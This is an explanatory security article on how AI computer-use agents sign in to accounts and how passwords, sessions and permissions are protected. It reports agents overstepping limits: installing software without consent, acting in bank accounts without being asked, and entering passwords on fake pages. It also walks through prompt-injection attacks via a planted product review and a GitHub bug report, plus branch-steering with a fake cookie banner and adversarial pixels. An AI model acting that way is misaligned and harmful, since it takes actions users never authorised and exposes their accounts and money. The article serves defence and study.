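1Password's main autofill on the Mac comes closest to an address check. It requires the program to have a valid signature from a developer Apple has verified, and compares the program's identifier with those known to belong to that developer. If two running programs use the same identifier, it does not fill the login. The user also confirms the first fill into each program. But 1Password can also fill logins from a search window called Quick Access, which did not check which program would receive the password.

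Password managers have a much harder time identifying programs on Windows. Programs don't have to be signed, and any program can change its window's title. 1Password for Windows filled the chosen login into whichever window was active.

Infantino and colleagues obtained test usernames, passwords and one-time codes from all five products, typically in less than 20 seconds per login. On macOS and Windows, the user would have noticed little or nothing. On Linux, the attacks worked against the two products available there, 1Password and KeePassXC, but the password manager's windows stayed visible. On macOS, the researchers also obtained the account password and Secret Key for 1Password itself, which Zenity Labs' second attack on Comet also targeted.

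In most of these results, the password managers could not tell a key press by the user from one that another program had generated. Checking the receiving program can't fully make up for this weakness if the product also offers a route without that check.

All the vendors acknowledged the findings. Keeper and MacPass were working on fixes when the paper appeared, and Keeper paid the researchers a reward. 1Password replied that it wanted to add defences but was "really restricted by the platform". That explanation is fair on Windows but less convincing on macOS, where 1Password already had a good check and had left it out of Quick Access. The researchers tested 1Password 8.10.48, and the Claude integration requires 8.12.28 or later, so some of the weaknesses may no longer exist.

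The attacks do not directly apply to passkeys, which put no secret into a form.

### From a malicious program to an agent

The study included no AI agents, but a desktop agent starts with much of what the malicious program needed. OpenAI's Codex, an agent for programmers, requires Accessibility and screen recording permissions on a Mac, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026). Claude requires the same two permissions, according to iGeeksBlog's *Claude Code can now use your Mac in the background*.

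The agent's maker adds restrictions that a malicious program would not have. OpenAI stated in June 2026 that Codex could see and act only in apps the user had allowed. Anthropic also asks the user to approve each app. If these limits hold, a planted instruction can't make the agent open the password manager unless the user has allowed that app. The user should never allow it, especially not with the "Always allow" option that Codex offers.

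A password manager could enforce the same limit itself. Infantino and colleagues built prototypes for macOS and Windows that detect key presses generated by software and warn the user. They suggest that a finished product could lock the vault instead. Since an agent also types through software, locking the vault would stop it from operating the password manager by keyboard, even if the agent's maker hadn't restricted it. But assistive technology generates key presses too, and blocking all software-generated key presses would shut out people who depend on it.

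### When commands run as the user

Some agents can use a command line as well as click, so they may be able to run code with the user's permissions. 1Password accepts the risk of an attacker who can do that.

Operating systems grant access largely by user account. A program that the user starts can normally open her documents, change her settings and start other programs. If an agent's commands run directly on her computer, under her account and without further restriction, the agent is in the position 1Password describes. Even an agent with no bad purpose can do damage if it follows a planted instruction, or if it runs an installation script from an untrustworthy source without recognizing what the script does.

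Code that copies a locked 1Password vault can't read it, because 1Password keeps the vault encrypted on disk. Once the user unlocks the vault, however, code running on the same computer can interfere with the programs that handle the password. 1Password's *DEF CON 2024 Disclosure* describes an earlier case. Robinhood's security team found that malicious software on a user's computer could exploit the link between 1Password's desktop app and the browser, which had no way to confirm that the extension at the other end was genuine.

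In *Towards Capable and Secure Autonomous Computer-Use Agents*, Mahdy and Rubio-Medrano (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 3.5 installed software without consent in every run of their planning task. They ran each task only five times, and that model is long out of date, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents. However, agents still commonly have the permission that allowed these installations.

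Makers therefore try to restrict commands with a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a program can use. Codex has separate sandbox and approval settings for its commands. But an agent with permission to click can open a terminal window and type commands there, which run outside its sandbox. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex App Computer Use*, lists rules that stop Codex from operating terminal programs, controlling itself, logging in as an administrator or approving macOS security prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, instead warns the user before she approves an app that gives access to the command line, files or system settings. If she approves a terminal anyway, Claude can run commands under her account, and the sandbox around its own command tool gives little protection.

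### What a separate account or machine changes

If the agent runs under a separate user account that is not an administrator and has no access to the user's folders, the operating system ordinarily stops its commands from reading her documents, her browser's cookies or her password manager's memory. This works without the agent's cooperation, but it fails if she shares the wrong folder with that account or if an attacker finds a flaw that gives him administrator rights.

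A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. An attacker who controls everything inside it still has to get through the software that runs it to reach the host computer, so the boundary is usually stronger than one between two user accounts. Shared folders and a shared clipboard weaken that boundary.

Neither arrangement protects a password that the user brings into the agent's account or virtual machine. If she unlocks her vault in the agent's account, the agent's code again runs in the same account as the vault. If she types a password into a browser in the virtual machine, code in that machine may be able to read it. Everything she leaves outside stays out of reach. The agent's account should therefore hold only the few logins its tasks need, because putting her full 1Password vault there would remove most of the benefit.

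An agent can also be partly inside a virtual machine. Claude Cowork normally runs commands in one, but its computer use takes place on the user's real desktop, according to an Anthropic warning quoted by Pluto Security, a security company. The virtual machine keeps Cowork's commands away from the user's files, except those she gives it, but doesn't limit what Cowork does by clicking in her apps.

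### Copilot Studio's stored logins

Companies can go further and give the agent its own computer, as Microsoft advises for computer use in Copilot Studio, its service for building agents. Lazrek (2026) announced the full release of computer use on 13 May in *Computer-using agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio are now generally available*. Many of the details below come from Microsoft's documentation of April to June 2026, parts of which still described the features as previews.

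Suppose the lens shop's owner wants an agent to log in to a manufacturer's website every night, download the delivery list and update her stock program. As the agent's builder, or "maker" in Microsoft's terms, she enters a username and password for each login, along with the website or program it belongs to. She can keep the passwords in encrypted storage in Power Platform, the family of Microsoft business tools that includes Copilot Studio, or in her company's own Azure Key Vault, a cloud service for secrets. When a sign-in prompt appears during a run, the tool uses the login saved for that website or program.

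Microsoft's *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation at scale* says that credentials are "never exposed to the AI model". It does not explain how a password gets from storage into the login box, or whether the tool stops taking screenshots while that happens. The claim is plausible, since software outside the model can fill in the box, but Microsoft gives less detail to support it than 1Password does for its Claude integration.

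The tool matches logins to websites by domain, much as a password manager does. An entry for the main address covers all its pages. The maker can use an asterisk to include every subdomain, but she should do this only if she trusts whoever runs each one.

For a desktop program, the tool matches the product name or the process name shown in Windows Task Manager. Infantino and colleagues found that such names are weak evidence of identity in other products, but they did not test Copilot Studio. Microsoft's examples of program names include its Edge browser. A maker should not save a website's login under a browser's name, because that name does not identify the page open in the browser.

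A dedicated machine makes the weak match more acceptable. If the computer runs only the stock program and a browser, an attacker must first get a false program onto it. Microsoft recommends such machines, along with accounts that have minimal permissions, a list of permitted websites and controls on which software can run. The shop can use its own computer or a pool of virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud, which it manages under its usual policies. Microsoft's *Configure where computer use runs* also describes a ready-made hosted browser but advises against using it for production work. The hosted browser can't run the shop's stock program.

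Microsoft says stored passwords may not work in programs built with Electron or Java, command-line programs, or programs that run through Citrix, a system for using software on a remote computer. The Citrix limitation could matter to companies with old internal systems, which often can't be automated any other way.

### Who acts with whose access

Besides its list of stored website and program logins, Copilot Studio has a setting for the credentials the agent uses to operate the machine. By default, these belong to the person who made the agent. If the shop's owner shares her agent with an assistant, Microsoft warns, the assistant can act with the owner's access on that machine. He can do this without needing or learning a password. If he uses the agent in a conversation, the tool also shows him screenshots of what the agent does.

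Alternatively, each person can use their own credentials, so that an assistant without access to the machine can't run the agent there. Microsoft (2026) planned a control that lets administrators require this by blocking makers' credentials, partly to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive systems. According to a Microsoft notice reposted by Itelio, the control was due for general release on 25 August 2026 and is off by default. A company that shares agents should consider turning it on, but an agent that runs at night has no user present to supply their own credentials.

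### Runs with nobody present

The main appeal of stored logins is that an agent can run nightly jobs unattended. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that logs in to a supplier's portal and a desktop business system every night. 1Password for Claude would need the owner's fingerprint each night, whereas in Copilot Studio the owner consents when she stores the password, perhaps months earlier.

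If text planted in a delivery list tells the agent to log in to another account at three in the morning, nobody sees a window naming that account, so nobody has a chance to notice the strange request. The user has to protect herself by limiting which logins she stores. An agent with two logins can misuse both accounts, so she should not add a third in case it proves useful.

Copilot Studio can pause a run and email a reviewer for help, and it stops the run if nobody answers before the time limit. Microsoft tells reviewers not to submit usernames, passwords or PINs, because the company's logs may keep the replies and authorised colleagues may be able to read them. A reviewer who is asked for a password should therefore refuse, even if the email looks genuine. The model decides when to ask for help, and Microsoft warns against relying on it to do so.

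One-time codes are another obstacle, because Microsoft's form for stored logins has fields for a username and password but not for the secret key that generates the codes. If the manufacturer's website asks for a code at night, the run will probably fail. The owner may be tempted to switch off the second factor, but that would make the stored password more valuable to a thief. A separate account with few permissions would be a better solution, if the manufacturer offers one.

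Even without an attack, many runs may not finish. In June 2026 Microsoft put the tool's success rate at about 80% for web tasks and 35% for desktop programs. If those rates applied independently to the web and desktop halves of the shop's job, both would succeed on about 28% of nights (0.80 × 0.35). A simple, well-described task could do much better, and the rates may have improved since. An unattended run that stops halfway can leave a signed-in program open until morning, so the owner needs to check how runs end as well as whether the stock figures are right.

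Personal agents are also starting to work unattended. Since May 2026, Codex has been able to operate apps on a locked Mac after the user sends a task from her phone. It can work in a program where she is already signed in, but if the program asks for a password, she isn't at the computer to type it. Vaughan, summarising OpenAI's advice, writes that computer use "is not designed for unattended credential-touching workflows".

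### Typing a password on a shared desktop

When the user is there, she could in principle type the password herself, as in takeover mode. OpenAI could stop the screenshots of a remote browser because that browser was all the agent could see. On a shared desktop, more has to disappear from the agent's view:

- the login window, including any button that reveals the password;
- the password manager, if she looks the password up there;
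- the clipboard, if she copies it;
- messages and notifications that show a one-time code.

The agent must also stop reading the text descriptions that programs provide for assistive technology, since these can contain what a screenshot shows and sometimes more. Codex can use the clipboard in apps the user has allowed, so a password the user copied could still be there when the agent resumes.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft do not appear to document a pause of this kind for logins to native applications. The nearest documented feature is in Claude Code, which hides other apps when Claude takes control of the screen and leaves the user's terminal window out of the screenshots. An agent's maker can therefore keep a window from the model while the user still sees it. But the feature hides apps that Claude has no permission to use, whereas a login window belongs to the app Claude is working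 in, which Claude can see.

Even the separation between apps is incomplete. Anthropic explained in August 2026 that a link clicked in an approved email app may open in Chrome even if Chrome hasn't been approved. Claude's software can hide the Chrome window from the model but can't stop the link from opening.

In September Anthropic also let Claude work in the background while the user does something else, according to Android Authority. Claude waits for the user to finish typing before it takes over the keyboard. This keeps the two from typing over each other, but it doesn't guarantee that Claude will stop looking at an approved app while the user enters a password.

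According to Vaughan, OpenAI advises users not to have a password manager visible while the agent works. Before starting a task, users can also sign in to the program, close the password manager and copy something harmless to replace the password on the clipboard. If a login appears halfway through, they can stop the agent before signing in, which in Claude Code takes one press of the Escape key. The agent may then lose its place and have to start again.

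1Password's Claude integration fills logins only on websites, so it can't yet log an agent in to a desktop application. If a service has both a website and a desktop program, the website is the better choice for an agent, because the password manager can check the site's address.

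## What a signed-in agent can do, and how it is limited

Suppose the lens customer types her password into ChatGPT's form, or 1Password fills it in at the correct address, and the model never sees it. On the way to her past orders, the agent reads a product review with a planted instruction to update her delivery address before ordering because she has moved. The agent opens the address book, saves a stranger's address and clicks "Buy again". Because the agent is using her session, the shop treats each step as hers, charges the card on file and posts the lenses to the stranger.

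An attacker can misuse a signed-in agent without having the password, and the agent can also cause harm by mistake, such as by ordering six boxes instead of one. *1Password Now Has A Tool For Logging Agents Into Your Accounts*, an article about 1Password for Agents on the technology news site Lowyat.NET, calls giving an AI model control of an account a gamble with or without the password. Once the agent is signed in, the user depends on limits set by the agent's maker, the shop and the user herself.

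### Which sites the agent may open

By default, ChatGPT's cloud browser asks the user before it opens a website for the first time. OpenAI offers three levels of permission:

- **Always ask:** the user reviews every request to open a new website.
- **Auto approve:** ChatGPT reviews the address itself and asks her only if it seems unsafe.
- **Always allow:** ChatGPT can open any website. OpenAI advises against this.

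She can also allow or block individual sites, and those choices override the general setting.

A program can enforce "Always ask" or a block by comparing the address with a list and, if necessary, waiting for the user's answer, regardless of what the model has read. "Auto approve" relies on the model's assessment of the address, so a convincing fake may get through. For the lens order, the customer could allow the shop and block her email. A planted instruction to look for a password reset code in her inbox would then fail.

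None of these settings limits what the agent does on the shop's website. The list of past orders and the address book are both on that site, so an agent allowed to use one can also use the other.

### Which actions need approval

OpenAI therefore handles consequential actions separately. Notebookcheck reported in August 2026 that ChatGPT asks the user to confirm each booking or payment, even on a site she has approved. In 2025, the earlier ChatGPT agent needed the user's approval before checking out a shopping cart, and she had to supervise sensitive tasks in a "watch mode". But in some other cases, the agent could carry on if she didn't answer its question.

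Software can hold back a payment until the user answers, but the system must first detect that a click will make one. The agent's command specifies only a click at a certain point on the screen, and the same command could enlarge a photograph or place an order. Telling these apart probably takes a model that reads the page, and a model can misjudge a button labelled "Continue". OpenAI does not explain how ChatGPT decides which actions are consequential.

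An address change is neither a booking nor a payment. If ChatGPT changes the address without asking and then requests approval for one box of lenses at the usual price, the customer will see the order she wanted and approve it. She should look for the delivery address in the confirmation, and open the order page herself if it isn't there.

Anthropic's Chrome extension can ask the user to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, "Allow this action" covers one action and "Always allow actions on this site" covers everything Claude does there from then on. On some websites, Claude needs approval for every action. Asking about every action relies least on a model's judgement, because no model has to decide which clicks matter, but it also requires the most work from the user. A lens order can easily take fifteen or twenty clicks, and someone who has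 approved fourteen harmless ones will be tempted to choose "Always allow".

### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting designed on the assumption that a prompt injection will sometimes succeed. OpenAI first offered it to enterprise customers in February 2026 and began extending it to personal and self-serve business accounts in early June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*.

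To steal data through ChatGPT, an attacker has to get it sent to a server he controls, for example by having ChatGPT load an image from that server with the data in the image's address. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables" tools he could use for this. It limits web browsing to cached copies of pages, so no live request leaves the network OpenAI controls. Because software enforces this limit, a model that follows a planted instruction can't lift it.

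The planted text still reaches the model. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that an injection in a cached page or an uploaded file can still affect an answer. OpenAI also does not promise that data can never escape. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, it named connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks.

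Simon Willison, the developer who popularised the term "prompt injection", welcomed the setting but inferred from it that ordinary ChatGPT can't fully stop a determined attempt to steal data. Otherwise, OpenAI wouldn't need a special mode to block these routes.

Lockdown Mode switches off agent mode, deep research, live access to connected services and any action that changes something in them, so the customer can't have the agent order her lenses while it is on. It suits someone who wants ChatGPT to summarise confidential documents, but OpenAI says most users don't need it.

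### Keeping other accounts out of the browser

A user can limit the agent's reach and still get her lenses by giving it a browser that is signed in to only one site. OpenAI's built-in browser for the desktop app keeps its state separate from the user's Chrome, so the accounts open in Chrome aren't automatically open to ChatGPT. If the agent works inside Chrome, she can create a separate profile, which has its own cookies, and sign in there only to the lens shop.

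If a planted instruction then sends the agent to her email, the agent finds a login page because its browser has no cookie for her email account. This protection doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. In the Comet attack, by contrast, the agent shared a browser with an unlocked vault. The protection is weaker if she uses "Sign in with Google" at the shop, because that leaves a Google session in the agent's browser, which may also give the agent access to her email.

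| Control | What makes the decision | What it does for the lens order |
|---|---|---|
| "Always ask", or a blocked site | A fixed rule and the user | Can keep the agent out of her email, but not out of the shop's address book |
| "Auto approve" | A model's opinion of the address | May stop a suspicious site |
| Confirmation of payments | The user, once the product has recognised a payment | Can stop an unwanted order, but may miss an address change |
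| Approval of every action | The user | Can stop an address change if she reads each request |
| Lockdown Mode | Fixed software limits | Prevents the order altogether |
| Separate browser or profile | The cookies that are present | Protects her other accounts, but not the one at the shop |

### A plan written before the agent sees the page

In all the arrangements that allow the order, the same model reads the shop's pages and chooses the next click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a paper from January 2026 by Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), divides this work between two models. It builds on CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents that use well-defined tools, such as a function for sending an email. Applied to the lens order, the method would work roughly like this:

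1. A planning model receives the customer's request and a list of available functions. It never sees the screen. It writes a complete program for the task, including what to do if a cookie banner appears or a button is missing.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs information from the screen, it calls a second model that can see it. That model describes the page or returns the coordinates of an item, such as the "Buy again" button.
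4. Another call compares the description with a condition the planner wrote in advance, such as "the page shows past orders".
5. The program follows the branch that fits the answer, and clicks or types.

The planner has to cover many possible situations in advance. Its programs averaged 213 lines, with about 41 function calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run didn't use. By comparison, plans for AgentDojo, a test with well-defined tools, averaged 52 lines and five calls.

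In return, the user gets control-flow integrity, a guarantee that text on a page cannot add steps to the plan or change their order. The planted review reaches only the second model, which can answer questions but can't issue commands. The lens plan has no step that types a new address, so the agent won't type one.

The guarantee covers the steps but not what each click hits. If an attacker deceives the second model, it may return the wrong coordinates or a false description, causing the program to click the wrong thing or take the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and demonstrated it in two ways.

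The first attack put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. Almost every plan for a website includes a step that looks for a cookie banner and clicks it, so the attacker didn't need to know much about the task. The agent clicked the fake banner and landed on the attacker's page. This would be a serious problem just before a login, because the agent might then sign in on that page. A password manager that checks the page's address would not fill in the form.

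In the second attack, the researchers altered the pixels of an advertisement on a medicines website. The changes looked like random noise to a person, but they made the second model click a particular drug instead of the link the task required, and give a plausible reason. They computed the changes from the internal workings of UI-TARS, a small model that anyone can download. An attacker can't compute them directly from a model whose maker keeps it private.

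Foerster and colleagues also tried two defences in which other models checked the second model's answers. One compared the answers with the page's underlying structure. It caught the simpler fake banner in six of ten runs and raised false alarms on four of 17 harmless tasks. The other also used the screenshot. It caught a more advanced fake banner in five of ten runs and raised false alarms on three of 17 harmless tasks. Both defences raised false alarms mostly because they mistook a real cookie banner for a fake. The samples are small, but the checks missed about half the attacks and interrupted about a fifth of the harmless tasks, so they are not ready for use.

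The plan limits what an attacker can still do. One wrong answer from the second model is enough to send the agent to the attacker's site or make the task fail. A fraudulent transfer is harder, because the user's task must already include a transfer, the agent must be signed in, and the attacker must falsify at least two answers consistently, such as the recipient and the confirm button. The attacker can steal data only if the plan both reads and sends something. The lens order includes a purchase, so a misdirected click could buy the wrong product.

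### The cost in completed tasks

Foerster and colleagues tested how the defence affects task completion on OSWorld, a collection of 369 computer tasks in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Without the defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the tasks within 15 steps. With the defence, the system completed 28.4% of those 109 tasks with its first plan, and 56.9% with at least one of five plans.

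The paper's abstract gives the higher figure, "up to 57%" of performance retained. That figure depends on being able to run five plans and pick the one that worked, which is reasonable for changing a font but not for ordering lenses. A plan that fails late may already have placed an order, so 28% is the more realistic figure for purchases.

The paper also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small models, but this compares three attempts with the defence to one without it. On first attempts alone, UI-TARS completed 51 tasks with the defence and 60 without it, out of the 339 that OSWorld can score automatically. The loss is still small for such a strict guarantee.

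The defence used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and 6.6 times as many with both checks added. A variant that called the planner again at every step used nearly 30 times as many.

The results depended more on the planner than on the model that looked at the screen. Of nine planners tested on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed 12 and the weakest two completed four. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, so newer planners may well do better. But no planner can write a program for a task whose steps are in text it isn't allowed to read, as when the customer asks the agent to do whatever her optician's latest email says.

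The researchers also briefly mention that the customer, or a program acting for her, could inspect a written plan before the agent carries it out. Approving one plan is less tiring than approving twenty clicks.

### Delegated tokens

The lens shop's session cookie lets an agent do everything a customer can do. A site could instead issue a delegated token, a credential that lets a program do specific things on the user's behalf for a limited time. The usual standard is OAuth. The agent's maker sends the user to the site, where she signs in and sees what the agent is asking for. If she agrees, the agent gets the token and never needs her password. The site can cancel the token without signing her out or making her change her password.

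A good token for the lens customer would let the agent read her past orders and, before midnight, place one order to the address on file. The shop's server would refuse an address change even if the planted review had persuaded the agent to request one. This is stronger than a confirmation window because the program asks for each action by name and the server checks that name against the token's permissions, so nothing has to guess what a click means.

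A token can also give an agent far too much access. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a malicious bug report in a public GitHub repository caused an agent to read the user's private repositories and publish their contents. A single token covered every repository the user could open. Most tokens, like session cookies, also work for whoever holds them. A newer addition to OAuth ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a stolen copy is useless without the key.

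A setting in the agent's own app can't replace a narrow token. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an option that lets ChatGPT read from a connected app without asking but makes it ask before changing anything. OpenAI says these settings don't alter the access the app's provider has granted. Someone who steals a token that allows changes can therefore make them, whatever the setting.

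The lens shop probably offers no tokens. To provide them, it would have to build an interface for programs, divide its functions into permissions and give customers a page for granting and withdrawing those permissions. A small shop gains little from this as long as nearly all its customers use the website. Even services built for AI agents often don't do it. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. Until shops like this offer tokens, an agent working for ordinary shoppers has to use the website and its all-purpose session.

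### The Agent Authenticator proposal

Unlike fixed keys, passkeys can't leak as text and work only at the right address. But a program can't enrol a passkey by itself, and each use requires a human gesture, such as a fingerprint, so an agent that calls a service forty times in an hour would need its user beside it. Ganesan's proposal of November 2026 keeps the useful properties of passkeys and replaces the gesture on routine calls with a signed list of permissions.

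The design treats the agent as untrusted. A separate program, the authenticator, holds the keys in the computer's secure hardware, which can sign with a key but never hands it over. The software that launches the agent and manages its network connections is called the runtime. Setting up and using a credential takes these steps:

1. The runtime asks a service to register the agent, and the service replies with a random number.
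2. The authenticator creates a key pair for that service alone and produces evidence, tied to the random number, of how well the hardware protects the private key.
3. The user reads a plain-language statement of what the agent may do, called a mandate, and signs it with her own passkey. It names the permitted services and actions, the actions that need her fresh approval, and an expiry date.
4. The service checks all this and stores the public key as a separate credential on her account, which she can cancel by itself.
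5. When the agent later wants to act, the service sends a challenge. The runtime takes the service's address from the live connection, so the agent can't misstate it.
6. The authenticator signs only if the mandate covers the service and the action. If the action needs fresh approval, it first sends a summary to the user's phone, and her passkey signature there is valid for that one action.
7. The service verifies the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.

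A mandate for the lens shop could allow orders but require fresh approval for a new delivery address. The planted review could still make the agent request the change, but the customer's phone would show her exactly what the agent was about to do. A copy of the shop at another web address would get nothing, because no key exists for that address.

The agent could still misuse whatever the mandate allows, for example by ordering too many boxes. Ganesan acknowledges other weaknesses. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so malicious software might impersonate the agent, and an attacker with administrator rights could defeat the check. Users may also approve requests on their phones without reading them.

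Ganesan has not built a full version, so there are no measurements of speed, cost or how people use it. He judges from reports of five real incidents that the design would have blocked three and contained the other two. Several of the parts already exist, including the OAuth standards for exchanging tokens and tying them to keys. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, has set up working groups on authentication for agents, and the US standards agency NIST has started a project on agent identity.

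The proposal is for programmers' agents, which publish code and manage cloud services. The services they use already have interfaces for programs, but the lens shop would have to add such an interface before it could accept a mandate. For services that support no part of the proposal, Ganesan suggests that a broker handle the old kind of token without exposing it to the model, much as CapSeal does with API keys.

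### Asking again before a sensitive change

The shop can protect its customers without any new standard by asking for fresh authentication before it changes an address or a payment card. But if it asks for a password or one-time code, the customer may never see the request, because one 1Password approval apparently covers repeat fills during the same run.

A request to the customer's phone works better, especially if it describes the change she is approving. "Confirm delivery to 14 Mill Lane" gives her a reason to refuse that "Enter your code" does not. A passkey that needs her fingerprint would also bring her back into the task, although the ordinary passkey prompt doesn't describe the change. She must be available to respond, so an order placed overnight would have to wait.

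### Agents that sign their requests

A shop that wants stricter rules for agents than for people first has to tell them apart. In 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed parts of every web request it sent, using a published standard, HTTP Message Signatures. It also added a header naming chatgpt.com as the source, and the website could verify the signature. The request's ordinary description of the browser, which any program can fake, could still look like Chrome's.

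With this information, the lens shop could let ChatGPT view orders but send address changes to the customer for approval. The signature identifies the company whose agent sent the request, but it doesn't show whether the customer asked for the action, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction signs its requests the same way. Agents that work in the user's own browser are harder to spot because their requests come from her computer with her cookies, and look much like her own unless the agent's maker adds a signature.

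### Banks turn agents away

In October 2026, several banks were already blocking agents. Axios reported on 22 October that major US banks had detected outside agents working in customers' accounts. In many cases the customers had given an agent their username and password, which usually breaks the bank's terms. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Axios reporter Madison Mills said some agents also appeared to have done things their users hadn't authorised, in one case calling a bank with a complaint without first asking the customer.

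Mills said the agents were largely following their users' instructions, and according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, no confirmed report showed a customer losing money. A banking source told Reuters that activity isn't automatically unauthorised if the customer chose to share the login. Axios reported that agents had exceeded their instructions, but it relied on unnamed sources, so it is uncertain how often this happened.

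Banks can see an agent without knowing whose instructions it is following. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) cites a senior bank official who told Axios that banks struggle to tell one agent from another, and an authorised agent from one that has gone wrong. Signed requests would help banks tell agents apart, but not recognise one that has gone wrong.

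IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that JPMorgan Chase had moved to block outside agents that use customers' credentials, and that Citigroup forbids them to log in or make transactions but still allows read-only access through approved data-sharing services. The broker Charles Schwab blocks agents, including Meta's Muse, and its chief executive put the number at "tens and twenties" a week. Schwab is also developing connections that would let an agent check balances and do research but not move money.

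Banks can afford to build read-only access for agents, using delegated tokens with narrow permissions. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, thought banks should support agents their customers have authorised, and suggested read-only access for banks that want limits. He put full access with the user's credentials in "a different risk category". Read-only access would prevent unauthorised transfers, but an agent could still leak account information. Sharing data this way doesn't always avoid passwords. Muse reads accounts through services such as Plaid, which some users connect by providing their bank login and others by approving access on the bank's own site.

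1Password for Agents came out on the day of the Axios report. UA.News' *1Password launches platform for AI agents to log in without password access*, which relays TechCrunch's coverage, mentions both, along with a Chase representative's advice not to share logins with anyone. A customer who uses 1Password can say she never showed the agent her password, but the agent is still in her account, and a bank that requires people to log in themselves would still object. If the agent then sends money to the wrong person, who bears the loss depends on the circumstances, the law and her contract with the bank. She should check her bank's rules before she approves the login.

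Some firms let agents in but limit the possible loss. By June 2026 the broker Robinhood had accounts made for agents, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. These accounts keep the agent's money separate from the customer's other money, set limits and include a switch to stop the agent. The customer still bears the risk. The lens customer can copy part of this by replacing the card on file with a prepaid one that holds only enough for one order. The parcel could still go to a stranger, but the agent couldn't pay for a second order.

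## The two approaches compared, attack by attack

The limits on a signed-in agent work much the same way however it logged in. The login designs differ mainly in what can go wrong before that point, and the lens order can be run through each of them. The comparison covers four:

- The agent holds the password, because the customer put it in her request.
- She types it in takeover mode, as in ChatGPT agent from July 2025. Quick Online Tips' *How to Use ChatGPT Agent in 2026* (2026) quotes OpenAI's notice that this product "is no longer available". Its successor offers takeover only as a fallback.
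- She types it into the separate sign-in form of ChatGPT's cloud browser, as of late November 2026.
- 1Password for Claude fills it in on her own Mac, as of August 2026.

| Event | Agent holds the password | Takeover mode | Separate sign-in form | Password-manager fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The password enters a log | Certain to be in the conversation | Unlikely, unless a secret is on screen when she returns control | Unlikely, if OpenAI's software works as described | Unlikely, if both companies' software works as described |
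| The agent opens a false login page | The model decides, often wrongly | She has to spot it | A review model or she has to spot it | 1Password refuses to fill |
| A planted instruction leads the agent towards the vault | No vault in reach, unless she connected one | No vault in the agent's browser | No vault in the agent's browser | Vault on the same computer, behind Agentic Mode and her approval |
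| The agent does harm after login | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| She approves without reading | No approval to give | A false site can get the password | A false site can get it if the review model also misses it | Only the saved site gets it, but the agent may enter an account it doesn't need |
| An attacker compromises the agent's provider | Gets passwords from old conversations too | Gets passwords typed during the break-in, and open sessions | Gets passwords typed during the break-in, and open sessions | Gets passwords filled while he controls Claude's app, and can misuse open sessions |

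### Before the login

Only the first design routinely puts the password in the conversation. The other three keep it out but handle the end of the login differently. In takeover mode, the customer has to choose a safe moment to return control. 1Password submits the form itself and clears the fields if the submission fails. OpenAI describes no such step for a failed login in the cloud browser, but the risk is probably small because the password field shows only dots.

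The designs differ most when the login page is fake. An agent that holds the password usually enters it, which happened in 86% of the runs in Guo and colleagues' comparison of models. Takeover mode leaves the decision to the customer, who sees the actual page. The form adds a review model, whose error rate OpenAI hasn't published. 1Password's address check is the only one of these safeguards that doesn't depend on a person or model recognising the fake.

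Typing the password is safer when an attacker wants the vault. The cloud browser has none of the extensions or saved passwords in the customer's own browser, so an agent working there can't open a vault unless the customer signs in to one. Claude's extension runs in the same Chrome browser as 1Password's, an arrangement that failed in Comet. Agentic Mode and the July change to automatic sign-in close the routes Zenity Labs used, but they add software to do what keeping the agent and the vault in separate browsers does by itself. An agent with a vault connector is the most exposed, because the connector is designed to let it read the vault.

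Since December, ChatGPT's dots have been able to fill a login into a cloud browser, which combines the two approaches. The vault is kept away from the agent, and only the login the user selects goes to the remote computer.

### After the login, and at the provider

The entries in the fourth row are all the same because the agent's session with the shop is valid in every case. Which browser the agent uses matters more here than how it logs in, because an agent in the customer's everyday Chrome may also find her email open, unless she has given the agent a separate profile.

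A break-in at the provider would do the most damage to a customer who put her password in a chat. An attacker could find and use it months later unless she had changed it or the provider had deleted the conversation. If she used takeover or the form instead, he could get her password only by being on the remote computer while she logged in, assuming OpenAI keeps its promise not to store what she types. But he could also steal the sessions stored there and use them without a password. An attacker who controlled the form could make it show the real shop's address while sending her password elsewhere.

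On the Mac, the password doesn't pass through Anthropic's servers, so a thief who copied everything on them wouldn't get it. To collect passwords, he would have to compromise the Claude app or extension and make it keep reading the page while 1Password filled in a login. He would then get one login at a time, each only after the customer approved its use, and not the whole vault. This is the best result in the row, but it applies only to the Mac version. When a password manager fills in a login in a provider's cloud browser, the exposure is closer to that of the sign-in form.

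### What she has to notice

If the agent holds the password, the customer sees no sign of a mistake at login and learns of it later from the results, such as a strange order.

In both takeover mode and the form, she has to notice whether the task needs a login and whether the address is the shop's. In takeover mode, she also has to check that no recovery code is on the screen before she returns control. With the form, she has to be suspicious if ChatGPT asks for the password anywhere else.

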